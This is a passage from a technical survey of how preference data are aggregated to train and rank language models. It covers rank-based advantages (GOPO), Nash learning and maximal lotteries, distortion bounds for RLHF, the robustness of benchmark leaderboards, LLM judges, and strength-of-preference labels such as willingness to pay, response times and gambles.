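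Gustafsson's argument applies in a weaker form, because its strict version needs weights that change with new information, and a developer's weights usually stay fixed. But standardising separately for each prompt still changes the exchange rate between rewards from prompt to prompt. Suppose there are two equally common prompts and two equally weighted rewards, with scores as in the bold and safe table. On each prompt, the two rewards rank the responses in opposite orders, and their standardised scores cancel exactly, whatever the mix of bold and safe responses in the sample. Training then favours neither response. Yet a model that always gave the safe response would average 4 on both rewards, compared with 3 for a model that always gave the bold one. A plain sum of the raw rewards would favour the safe response on each prompt by 8 to 6.

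The argument from equal say has less force for rewards than for moral theories. A developer chooses the rewards for a purpose and can try different weights, so the developer usually has some reason to prefer one exchange rate to another.

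## Training and evaluating on rankings alone

Standardising rewards removes each evaluator's unit and zero point, but training still depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards. A developer who distrusts those sizes can keep only each evaluator's ranking of the responses, but must then decide how much each place in a ranking counts and how to combine rankings that conflict.

### Evenly spaced ranks

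Choi and colleagues take this step with GOPO (group ordinal policy optimisation), a variant of GRPO from February 2026. It samples G responses to a prompt, ranks them by reward and discards the rewards. The response in place ρ, counting from the best, gets the advantage

$$A = 2 - \frac{4(\rho-1)}{G-1}$$

The best response therefore gets +2, the worst gets −2, and the others are evenly spaced between them. Choi and colleagues argue that reward models learn from comparisons, so they should be more reliable about which response is better than about how much better it is.

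They trained three sizes of the language model Qwen3 with both methods, using eight responses per prompt. The tasks were summarising online posts, chatting and following instructions. For summarising and chatting, GPT-5 compared the trained models' responses on five criteria, such as correctness and verbosity, and the response that won most criteria won the comparison. The table shows how often GOPO beat GRPO at the end of training, averaged over three levels of randomness in the models' word choice.

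| Model size | Summaries | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 56% | 52% |
| 4 billion | 51% | 54% |
| 8 billion | 56% | 57% |

At individual checkpoints, the win rate ranged from 46 to 62 per cent. GOPO had a clearer advantage in speed. It reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many training steps, and its responses at that point were about as good as those of the fully trained GRPO model. GOPO also achieved higher scores at earlier checkpoints on IFEval, which tests instruction following.

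### What the even spacing assumes

GOPO still makes cardinal assumptions. If a response beats a share w of the others in its group, the formula above becomes A = 4w − 2. This is a Borda score with the sampled responses as the reference set, and it treats every step down the ranking as equal. Suppose a reward model scores seven responses from 1.00 to 1.06, in steps of 0.01, and an eighth at −5. The table shows the advantages of four of these responses.

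| Reward | Advantage under GRPO | Advantage under GOPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1.06 | 0.39 | 2.00 |
| 1.03 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| 1.00 | 0.36 | −1.43 |
| −5 | −2.65 | −2.00 |

GRPO mainly teaches the model to avoid the last response. GOPO also pushes it strongly away from the response that scored 1.00, which may be as good as the best one. Ranks work better here if the −5 is a mistake, because they limit the effect of one wrong score, but worse if the differences of 0.01 are noise. Ranks also give a prompt whose eight responses are nearly identical as much weight as one whose responses differ greatly. GRPO has this problem too, because it scales every prompt's rewards to the same variance.

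The two methods also differ in the size of their training steps. Choi and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the expected squared noise in the gradient (the direction in which training changes the model's parameters) is proportional to the average squared advantage. That average is 1 for GRPO and 4(G + 1)/(3(G − 1)) for GOPO with G responses, or about 1.7 when G is 8. With two responses, both methods use only the order, but GRPO's advantages are +1 and −1 and GOPO's are +2 and −2.

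Choi and colleagues note that larger gradients make the model drift faster from its starting point. Since their main comparisons match training steps rather than drift, larger gradients may explain part of GOPO's lead. How much they explain depends on the optimiser, because common ones such as Adam largely cancel a constant change in gradient size. Even with Adam, larger advantages weaken the drift penalty relative to the reward. One could test this by multiplying GRPO's advantages by 1.31, the square root of 1.71, and rerunning the comparison.

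GOPO also reached a higher average reward than GRPO on the reward model's own scale, which includes the gap sizes that GOPO ignores. If misleading gap sizes had held GRPO back, we would expect GRPO to do well on that scale and badly with the judge. GOPO's lead on both suggests that ranks made optimisation more effective, but it is weak evidence that the gaps contained no information.

### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

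GOPO still takes its order from a single reward model, and when people disagree, that order is roughly Borda's. Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, does without a reward. It uses a model that predicts how likely a random person is to prefer one response to another. The language model then plays a game against versions of itself, in which each side gives a response and tries to produce the one that people prefer. Training looks for the policy

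$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

where P(π ≻ π′) is the chance that a random person prefers π's response to that of π′. The solution wins at least half its comparisons with any other policy. As Halpern and colleagues explain, for a single prompt with no drift penalty it is the maximal lottery, a rule that Germain Kreweras introduced in 1965 and Peter Fishburn developed in the 1980s.

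In the earlier cycle, three equal groups rank the responses A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Each response loses to one of the others by two to one. A model that gives each response a third of the time ties with every rival. If it gave A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each, a rival that always gave C would win 54 per cent of comparisons.

The probabilities change when the groups differ in size. Suppose 40 per cent of people rank the responses A, B, C, 25 per cent rank them B, C, A, and 35 per cent rank them C, A, B. A then beats B by 75 to 25, B beats C by 65 to 35, and C beats A by 60 to 40. In a three-way cycle, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

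| | First choice of | Average win rate against the other two | Probability in the maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 57.5% | 30% |
| B | 25% | 45.0% | 20% |
| C | 35% | 47.5% | 50% |

A has the highest Borda score, so standard reward fitting would rank it first. The lottery favours C, because only B beats C, and B loses heavily to A. The lottery uses the size of each majority but doesn't need a common scale of utility, because each person contributes one vote to each comparison.

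A response's probability can fall when people rank it higher. If some people who rank the responses C, B, A moved A above B, A's margin over B would grow, but A's probability would fall. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists monotonicity, which rules this out, among the properties that maximal lotteries lack.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues compared the two approaches on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, using 2,048 artificial comparisons of colours. When the preferences formed a cycle, a model trained by self-play named each of three colours about a third of the time, while standard RLHF chose one colour arbitrarily. In another test, three people in five preferred blue to red, and both methods chose blue. Adding green, which everyone ranked below red, made RLHF choose red, while self-play still chose blue. Exact copies of a response also don't change maximal lotteries,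 but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can, however close they are.

### What a randomised policy means for users

A maximal lottery can give different answers to the same question on different occasions. Suppose three equal groups have preferences that form a cycle. If the model always gives A, one group always gets its first choice, one its second and one its last. With the lottery, every group gets each of these a third of the time. The answers are no better on average, but the lottery spreads the disappointment equally and avoids breaking the cycle arbitrarily. This may suit a request for a poem better than a medical question, where people could reasonably expect the same advice each time.

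Nash learning usually doesn't randomize unless the preferences form a cycle. If 51 per cent of people prefer one answer and 49 per cent prefer another, Nash learning without a drift penalty always gives the first, and so does RLHF. Kim and colleagues object that a tiny shift in opinion would then reverse the policy. They want each answer's probability to reflect the share of people who rank it first. Pooled comparisons don't determine those shares, because populations with different first choices can produce identical win rates. Their method therefore works out which shares are possible given the win rates and chooses a policy close to them.

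This lack of variety matters more for systems that offer several answers and let the user choose. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, show that sampling a Nash-trained model repeatedly may add almost nothing, because every sample can be the majority's favourite. They instead design a game with k + 1 players to train a model that gives k answers. The user's favourite of these competes with the single answer from another model. At the game's equilibrium, the k-answer model has a win rate of at least k/(k + 1) against any single-answer model, or 80 per cent when k is four. They prove that no method can guarantee a higher rate in general.

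### How much average utility a method can lose

Because Nash learning counts votes, it can choose a response that most people slightly prefer and a minority strongly dislikes. Gölz and colleagues measure the possible harm by distortion, the largest value over all populations of

$$\frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility of the method's policy}}$$

A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, people get half the average utility they could have had. Gölz and colleagues assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that person i prefers x to y with probability σ(β(u_i(x) − u_i(y))). A larger β means that choices follow utilities more reliably. With unlimited data, the distortion of Nash learning is

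$$D(\beta) = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

which is close to β/2 when β is large. No method can guarantee a lower distortion from one comparison per person. For RLHF without a limit on drift, the distortion is at most D(β)², and for large β it is at least about β.

| β | How often people choose a response of utility 1 over one of utility 0 | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper bound for RLHF without a drift limit |
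|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The bounds get worse as people choose more consistently, because their choices then reveal less about strength of preference.

The population described earlier, with a small passionate minority, shows why some loss is unavoidable. Let β be 5. About 2.5 per cent of people give response A a utility of 1 and every other response 0. Everyone else gives A a utility of 0 and every other response 0.01. The minority choose A 99.3 per cent of the time, 49.3 points above an even split, and the majority choose it 48.8 per cent of the time, 1.2 points below. These balance, so A wins half its comparisons with each rival, and the rivals also tie with one another. The comparisons therefore don't distinguish A from its rivals, and a method can only guess which response it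 is. But A's average utility is 0.0247 and each rival's is 0.0098, so with many rivals the expected loss approaches a factor of 2.53.

Nash learning never does worse than this, and the proof is short. Let L = 1/4, the slope of the logistic function at zero, and let ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β, a quarter-like slope averaged over the whole range of utility differences. Because the function flattens as the gap grows, any two utilities u and v between 0 and 1 satisfy

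$$\sigma(\beta(u-v)) - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\le\; \beta\,(L u - \ell v)$$

Now let u come from the Nash policy's response and v from the response of the policy with the highest average utility. Averaged over people and responses, the left side is the Nash policy's win rate minus one half, which is at least zero. Therefore L times the Nash policy's average utility is at least ℓ times the highest average utility, and the ratio of the highest to the Nash policy's is at most L/ℓ, which equals D(β). Borda scores compare two responses only through their results against the other responses, so the proof for RLHF uses the inequality twice and its bound is D(β)².

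### The dispute over RLHF's worst case

When developers limit drift from the original model, RLHF can do far worse. This example follows a construction by Gölz and colleagues, with β = 10:

| | Utility for 3 people in 10,000 | Utility for everyone else | Average utility | Win rate against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1000 | 0.027% |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.035% |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.9997 | – |

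Suppose C is so common in the dataset that comparisons between A and B hardly affect the fit. B then gets a higher reward than A because it loses to C slightly less often. Suppose also that the original model gives A and B about half the time each and almost never gives C. A drift limit may let training shift probability freely between A and B without making C likely. The model trained with RLHF then nearly always gives B, although A's average utility is more than 300 times as high. Nash learning would use the direct comparison between A and B, which A wins 73 per cent of the time.

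In constructions like this, RLHF's distortion grows exponentially with β. It is unbounded if the dataset's pairs can follow any distribution, rather than each being two independent draws. Nash learning's distortion is at most D(β) in every case.

In 2026, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues replied in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that RLHF is "a decent utilitarian aligner". Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers. The reply traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the distribution of responses in the comparison data and that of the original model. It analyses RLHF with rewards clipped to prevent extreme values. In a representative case, the distortion is proportional to βB, apart from logarithmic factors, where B is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probabilities in the two distributions. If the distributions match, the distortion is proportional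 to β, as it is for Nash learning. The paper concludes that the loss is relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

This largely answers the objection that disagreement alone ruins RLHF. But B may not be small in practice, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small differences accumulate. If the dataset's source gives each token of a 300-token response a probability 10 per cent higher than the original model does, B is about 29. Collecting comparisons on the original model's responses removes the mismatch, at least at the start of training.

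### The shared scale inside the bounds

These results need more comparability than the word "ranking" suggests. Choices reveal utility gaps only relative to a person's noise, which has width 1/β here. Using the same β for everyone sets the exchange rate between people's utilities by assuming that equally consistent choices reflect equal differences in utility. This assumption fails for the careful and hasty evaluators described earlier, who differ only in their noise.

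A ratio of utilities also needs a meaningful zero. In the example with the passionate minority, A's average utility is 2.53 times that of its rivals. Adding 1 to every utility would lower this ratio to 1.015 without changing any choice or any difference between averages. A distortion of 2.53 is therefore alarming only if a utility of 0 means that the response is worthless. The bounds also describe the worst population rather than a typical one.

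*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) keeps the shared β but drops the requirement that everyone get the same policy. Suppose half of users get a utility of 1 from response A and 0 from B, and the other half the reverse. Any fixed lottery between A and B gives an average utility of 0.5, while a model that knows each user's type can give everyone 1. The paper's algorithm learns from one comparison per person and achieves the bound D(β) within every group that the developer names in advance, even when the groups overlap. The distortion approaches 1 in groups whose members share a favourite response that the drift limit allows.

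One test of the method used people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training and held-out ratings to measure utility. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Both figures are far below the worst-case bounds for large β, but they assume that a 7 from one coffee drinker means the same as a 7 from another.

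### Ranking models across benchmarks

People who compare language models across many tests also have to choose between scores and ranks. A mean score treats one point as equally valuable on every test. A mean win rate instead averages the share of other models that a model beats on each test, which amounts to Borda's rule with tests as voters.

HELM, a collection of benchmarks from Stanford, has used both mean win rates and mean scores. It began with mean win rates because its tests used different metrics, according to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026). In 2025, HELM Capabilities used mean scores, because win rates depend on which models are compared and react to tiny differences in scores. MTEB, a benchmark for systems that turn text into numerical representations, uses Borda's rule.

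Gordienko and colleagues asked how many tests a developer would have to include in a model's training data to put the model at the top of a leaderboard. They assumed that training on a test gives a perfect score on it and changes nothing else. For pairwise majority, the model had to win at least as many tests against each rival as it lost. The table shows the median number of tests across all the models they tried to promote.

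| Rule | MMLU, 57 subjects and 22 models | BIG-Bench Hard, 24 tasks and 4,507 models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

A model ranked by mean score can make up for many small deficits by gaining 50 points on one hard test. If it is ranked by win rate, it can gain no more on any test than the step from its current place to first, so it has to improve on more tests. For models already close to the top, how the rules compare is less clear. On BIG-Bench Hard, 0.98 per cent of models could reach first place by improving on five tasks or fewer under mean scores, 0.49 per cent under mean win rates and 0.33 per cent under pairwise majority.

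A ranking can resist cheating and still be inaccurate. Suppose model X scores 90, 62 and 71 on three tests, and model Y scores 60, 64 and 73. X has the higher mean, 74.3 to 65.7, but Y ranks first if we count tests won, because it beats X on two of the three. That ranking is convincing if the first test uses an inflated scale, but much less so if all three scores are percentages of equally important tasks.

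Another advantage of pairwise majorities is that adding a third model can't change the result between two others. Cycles are possible, but Gordienko and colleagues found a Condorcet winner, a model that beats every other by majority, on both benchmarks. If a cycle occurs, Kemeny's rule still gives a ranking. With the groups of 40, 25 and 35 per cent described above, it gives the order A, B, C and overrides only the smallest majority, the 60 per cent who prefer C to A. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) shows that similar rules can still disagree, with a six-model example in which Kemeny's rule and a method based on rank correlation put two of the models in opposite orders.

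### Ranks from several judges

Using ranks instead of scores removes differences in severity and spread between LLM judges. *Synthesizing Behaviorally-Grounded Reasoning Chains* (2025), a study of language models for personal finance, argues that judges' Borda points can be averaged without normalisation as long as the list of candidates is fixed. Swapping two neighbouring candidates in a judge's ranking changes each one's total by only one point. But adding or removing a candidate can change every total, which makes results from different dates hard to compare.

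Judges often disagree about the order even when differences in scale are removed. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) compared the model rankings of four judges, one Gemini model and three Claude models. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, ranged from 0.87 to 0.96 on the benchmark AlpacaEval but from 0.42 to 0.87 on Arena-Hard. A tau of 0.42 means that two judges put 29 per cent of pairs of models in opposite orders. Only the Gemini judge ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B on Arena-Hard. This may indicate a bias towards Gemini models, but truncated answers could also have affected the results.

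Discarding magnitudes can also lose useful information. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) combined judges' scores from differently worded versions of the same prompt and measured how well the combined scores correlated with human scores.

| Dataset | Most common score | Average score | Score with over half the votes, other items left out | The same, with averages for the other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
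| Upheld | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| LLM-Arena | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

Taking the most common score, which ignores how far apart the scores are, did worse than averaging on every dataset. Requiring more than half the votes did best, but this rule leaves out the items on which the scores disagree, and those are probably the hardest. When averages were used for the missing items, the rule did worse than plain averaging on two of the three datasets.

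Asking judges for comparisons instead of scores doesn't remove the problem of scale if they express their confidence as probabilities. *Who can we trust?* (2026) shows that fitting one Bradley–Terry model to several judges' probabilities gives the same result as averaging the probabilities first. If one judge is 95 per cent sure that A is better and two others put the chance at 30 per cent, the average is 52 per cent, so A wins although two of the three judges favour B. To address this, the paper adds a separate parameter for each judge, which is larger when the judge's probabilities are noisier or less consistent. This helps with overconfident judges only if their confidence is also erratic, since a judge can be consistent and still wrong.

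## Asking people how much better one answer is

Rankings aren't always enough to choose between models, because they leave out how much better one answer is than another. Suppose one model corrects dangerous advice in an answer to a medical question, and another slightly improves the style of two other answers. The second model wins on two prompts out of three, but most people would rather have the first. Whitfill and Slocum argue that developers should ask people how much each improvement is worth to them.

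### Why comparisons within a prompt are not enough

Whitfill and Slocum prove that a training method that learns only from comparisons between responses to the same prompt can't always find the best available model, however many comparisons it has. The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Model 1 gives the better answer to a medical question, and model 2 writes the better poem. The table shows model 1's advantage over model 2 under two possible sets of preferences.

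| | Medical question | Poem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set of preferences | +10 | −1 | +9 |
| Second set of preferences | +1 | −10 | −9 |

Under either set, a person picks model 1's medical answer and model 2's poem, so both sets produce the same data. A method that uses only these data must select the same model for both sets, and under one of them that model is the worse one.

The theorem assumes that people choose without random error, so it does not rule out inferring the size of gaps from how often people choose each answer, as Bradley–Terry fitting does. That inference can fail, as the earlier comparison of a spelling mistake with dangerous medical advice showed. The theorem also covers only comparisons between answers to the same prompt. A comparison across prompts, such as asking whether someone would give up the better poem to get the better medical answer, would distinguish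 the two rows of the table without asking how much better either answer is.

### Willingness to pay

Whitfill and Slocum instead asked labelers for the most they would spend to get the better response rather than the worse one. If w is the amount for moving from response y to response y′, training minimises

$$\big(r(x,y') - r(x,y) - w\big)^2$$

When people state in dollars how much better one answer is, the reward gaps for a poem and a medical answer share a unit. A constant added to every reward on a prompt still cancels, but it doesn't affect which model a person prefers. Whitfill and Slocum prove that two reward functions represent the same preferences between models exactly when r₁(x, y) = a r₂(x, y) + b(x), where a is a single positive multiplier for all prompts and b(x) is any constant for each prompt. A reward fitted to dollar amounts for every pair of answers therefore identifies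 the best model for one person, provided that an extra dollar is always worth the same to them.

Five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and freelance workers, valued the difference between responses in over 25,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's preference data. They reported that giving an amount took 6 to 10 per cent longer than only choosing the better response. The final dataset contains both dollar values and relative ones, because the study also tested a scale that set one reference improvement to 1 and measured all others against it.

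### What the experiments found

The most direct test used two models that differed on only three prompts, so that labelers could also say which model they preferred overall. Training could only shift weight from one model to the other. If each model gives one fixed answer per prompt, direct preference optimisation favours the model that wins more of the three prompts, while training on how much better each answer is favours the model with the larger total. In 401 trials, using these amounts led to the preferred model 90.3 per cent of the time, compared with 83.3 per cent for using choices between answers.

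The two methods picked different models in only 48 trials. Training on amounts picked the right model in 44 of these and training on choices in 16 (either pick counted as right if the labeler was indifferent). This is good evidence that people's amounts carry information about what matters to them. However, Whitfill and Slocum had piloted several designs and expanded this one after promising results, which may have inflated the difference. The test also seems to have compared each labeler's amounts with the same labeler's overall preference, so it supports adding one person's amounts across prompts, but not adding amounts from different people.

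In a second experiment, a reward model replaced the labelers. Training on its exact score gaps raised mean reward above the starting model's level by 50 per cent more than training on its choices did. Simulations like this can't test whether people share a scale. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) similarly simulates ratings from 1 to 10 by dividing true returns into ten equal intervals, so each rating has the same meaning by construction.

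The third experiment trained Mistral-7B, a small language model, on the real amounts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet classified the differences between responses as substantive or stylistic.

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Substantive differences only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Stylistic differences only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
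| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Training on how much better people rated one answer did not improve the model's overall accuracy. Its accuracy rose slightly on substance and fell by more on style, which is the shift one would hope for if improvements in substance matter more.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. Both models are close to chance on the first measure, and changing the strength of the drift penalty affected the results more than changing the labels did. With a weaker penalty the two scores were 50.0 and 65.0 per cent, and with a stronger one they were both 34.0. On Arena-Hard, wins rose by 55 per cent, but both models still won fewer than six comparisons in a hundred, and Whitfill and Slocum report no margin of error for this result. It is also unknown whether stronger models would gain as much.

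### Whose dollar counts

Labelers stated what they would pay but spent no real money. If that led someone to double every amount, the trade-offs between that person's prompts would stay the same. It would matter more if people overstated mainly the amounts for improvements that sound worthy, such as safety fixes. Whitfill and Slocum cite research that found no large difference between stated and real payments, but it dates from 2005 and concerned other goods.

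Combining several people's amounts into one reward is harder. A student who offers $2 for an improvement may care more about it than an executive who offers $10, because a dollar is worth more to the student. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's amounts by their standard deviation, reasoning that multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change the preference it represents. That is true of one person's reward, but using a different constant for each person changes how much each person counts in the combined reward.

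Suppose labeler 1 has given amounts of $10, $20 and $30, and labeler 2 has given $1, $2 and $3. The standard deviations are 8.2 and 0.82. On one prompt, labeler 1 would pay $10 to get A rather than B, and labeler 2 would pay $3 to get B rather than A.

| | Labeler 1, for A | Labeler 2, for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | 10 | 3 | A |
| After dividing by the standard deviation | 1.2 | 3.7 | B |

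Which result is right depends on why labeler 1's amounts are larger. If labeler 1 is richer or likes big numbers, rescaling is a sensible correction. If labeler 1 cares more about all the answers, rescaling removes a real difference. If labeler 1 received the medical questions and labeler 2 the poems, rescaling makes a $20 medical correction equal to a $2 improvement in a poem, which is the mistake that payments were supposed to prevent. Assigning pairs at random avoids the last case but not the first two.

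This rescaling is variance voting again, with people in place of theories and the labelled pairs as the reference set. Whitfill and Slocum say that they model only one preference, the developer's, and so avoid calling the rescaling a choice about fairness. On that view, the five labelers are all measuring the same quantity, and rescaling calibrates them. But the labelers were asked what they themselves would be happy to spend. Their answers matched only about 67 per cent of the time on a small set of shared pairs. In the training data, no two labelers valued the same pair, so those data can't be used to check whether the rescaled amounts agree.

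Whitfill and Slocum find it somewhat reassuring that the pooled amounts have a single peak after rescaling. This is weak evidence, because giving everyone the same spread tends to make their distributions overlap whether or not they mean the same thing by the same amount.

### Graded preferences

Other ways of measuring strength of preference also require a developer to assume that something is equal across people before adding up their results. The table lists that assumption for each method.

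| Method | What people must share |
|---|---|
| Willingness to pay | The value of a dollar, or the true spread of their values |
| Grades such as "slightly better" | The threshold for each grade |
| Two choices per person, or best of three | The amount of noise in choosing |
| Response times | Caution and noise while deciding |
| Choices between gambles | The value of the gap between two reference outcomes |

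Many preference datasets already include grades for how much better one answer is. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes two ways the earlier study HelpSteer2-Preference used them. One loss requires a larger reward gap when the preference is stronger, and the other gives stronger preferences more weight. With a weight of 3 for "much better" and 1 for "slightly better", one strong preference counts as much as three slight ones. The grades only rank preferences by strength, so someone has to choose these numbers.

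Kaufmann and colleagues avoid choosing them by ranking each annotator's comparisons from strongest to weakest and training the reward model so that its reward gaps follow that order. They never compare one annotator's "clear" with another's. They found a small gain from these labels. It may have been small because annotators had only two grades and used them unevenly, which left few usable rankings. Noise in people's reports of their own feelings may also have contributed.

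In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features. They prove that, for almost any threshold, asking each person once whether they prefer one response to another by more than that threshold is enough to recover the whole distribution of tastes in a population. They also prove that two ordinary comparisons per person are enough to recover this distribution, and that one is enough to identify the response with the highest average utility.

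That last result is consistent with the proofs that pooled comparisons can't identify average utility, because Ge and colleagues give every person's list of feature weights the same length (the squared weights add up to 1). Someone who cares ten times as much about everything as another person makes the same choices, and the model gives both people the same weights.

This shared unit depends on how the developer measures the features. Suppose one person values only brevity and another only detail, so each puts a weight of 1 on one feature. If the developer records brevity in numbers ten times as large, the first person's weight is still 1, but their utilities become ten times as large. The first person now has ten times the influence on the average, even though neither person's choices have changed.

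### More than one choice from each person

Asking the same person twice helps separate strong disagreement from general indifference. In an earlier example, 65 per cent of people prefer y by 2 points and 35 per cent prefer z by 8, and y wins 57.3 per cent of comparisons. Y can have the same win rate in a population where everyone slightly prefers it. But if each person compares the two responses twice, 50 per cent of people in the divided population choose y both times, compared with 33 per cent in the uniform population.

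Shirali and colleagues use pairs of answers like these to estimate how much people's reward gaps vary, then use that estimate to correct direct preference optimisation. The correction is approximate, and they tested it only on an artificial problem with 40 prompts and three types of user. In this test, it shifted the method from favouring responses in the middle towards those with the highest average reward.

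If every type of user judges every pair, an exact method exists. It keeps only the comparisons on which all types agree. Suppose there are two equally common types, one preferring y by 2 points and the other preferring z by 8. If they choose independently, the odds of their both choosing y rather than both choosing z are the product of their separate odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{both choose } y)}{P(\text{both choose } z)} = e^{2} \times e^{-8} = e^{-6}$$

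The logarithm is −6, the sum of the two gaps, so unanimous verdicts measure total utility, but the two types agree only 12 per cent of the time. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss that trains the language model directly and is guaranteed to find the right policy must discard the disagreements. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging their rewards keeps all the data.

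They tested the unanimous method on Llama-3-8B with simulated users who liked long, short or medium-length texts. Reward models trained this way agreed with the true average reward on 93.9 per cent of test pairs, compared with 89.6 per cent for ordinary training. The figures for direct preference optimisation were 71.7 and 67.4 per cent. The experiment drew new labels for each pair until all three types of user agreed, and the comparison does not count the discarded labels. It also gave every type the same choice noise, which put their utilities in the same unit.

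Best-of-three choices also show which tastes go together. Suppose two answers are long and one is short, and people split evenly on every pair. If half the people like short answers and half like long ones, the short answer wins half of the three-way choices and each long answer wins a quarter. If people's tastes for the three answers are unrelated, each answer wins a third. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that best-of-three choices can identify such correlations, while pairwise choices can't. As Halpern and colleagues note, the proof relies on structural assumptions about people's utilities.

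### Response times

The usual account of why people decide faster when they feel more strongly is the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence for one option builds up at an average speed v, the utility gap, with random fluctuations along the way. The person chooses when the evidence reaches a boundary b in favour of either option. If we score a choice of y as +1 and the other choice as −1, then

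$$P(\text{choose } y) = \sigma(2bv), \qquad \frac{\text{average choice}}{\text{average time}} = \frac{v}{b}$$

The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model. The second, for average response time, adds information when people already choose y almost every time. With b = 1, doubling the gap from 2 to 4 raises the chance of choosing y only from 98.2 to 99.97 per cent, but it halves the average time, from 0.48 to 0.25. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) likewise finds that response times are most useful when preferences are strong.

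*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) measures strength of preference by the ratio of choice to time and sets everyone's boundary to one half. But more cautious people have higher boundaries. For the same v, doubling a person's boundary doubles their Bradley–Terry gap and halves their ratio of choice to time. Caution therefore increases a person's influence under the Bradley–Terry method and reduces it under the ratio method.

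Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show how to recover the average utility gap in a mixed population even if each person answers only once. They convert each response time into a weight, give it a plus or minus sign depending on the choice, and average the results. With unlimited data, this removes the distortion that is unavoidable when using choices alone. The boundary can be unknown, but it must be the same for everyone. The size of the random fluctuations must also be the same for everyone, because the model measures v relative to it.

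The test on real people used 13,793 choices by 98 participants between a smaller sum of money today and $10 later. The score measured how closely the direction of the estimated weights on money and delay matched the average of separate Bradley–Terry fits for each participant, with 1 for a perfect match. From 5,000 anonymous choices, the method with response times scored about 0.998, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for choices alone. The improvement is consistent with the theory but small, and choosing between two sums of money involves far less reading than choosing between two chatbot answers.

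Response times did not help when Kaufmann and colleagues tested them on human preference data. They suspect this is because the recorded times included filling in other ratings and writing justifications. In their simulations, annotators worked at different speeds, and a method that used times without adjusting for this did worse than one that did not use times. Ranking times within each annotator worked better, needing 61 to 83 per cent of the data to match ordinary training. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) offers a loss that keeps small errors in the estimated time model from biasing the rewards, but lasting differences in caution between people are a separate problem.

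### Choices between gambles

Gambles measure strength of preference without using money or timing. Suppose someone is indifferent between a guaranteed improvement to a poem and a 1 per cent chance of a corrected medical answer, with no change otherwise. If that person follows expected utility theory, the medical correction is worth 100 times as much to them as the improvement to the poem. Because the gamble involves two prompts, it puts improvements to both on a common scale, which comparisons within a single prompt don't do.

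The method depends on people treating a 1 per cent chance as exactly half as good as a 2 per cent chance, which is hard to do consistently. It also gives each person a separate interval scale, so adding results across people requires weights that Harsanyi's theorem does not supply. A developer could set the gap between two reference outcomes to 1 for everyone, but that assumes everyone cares equally about the difference between them. Whitfill and Slocum suggest lottery choices as future work and have not yet compared them with payments.
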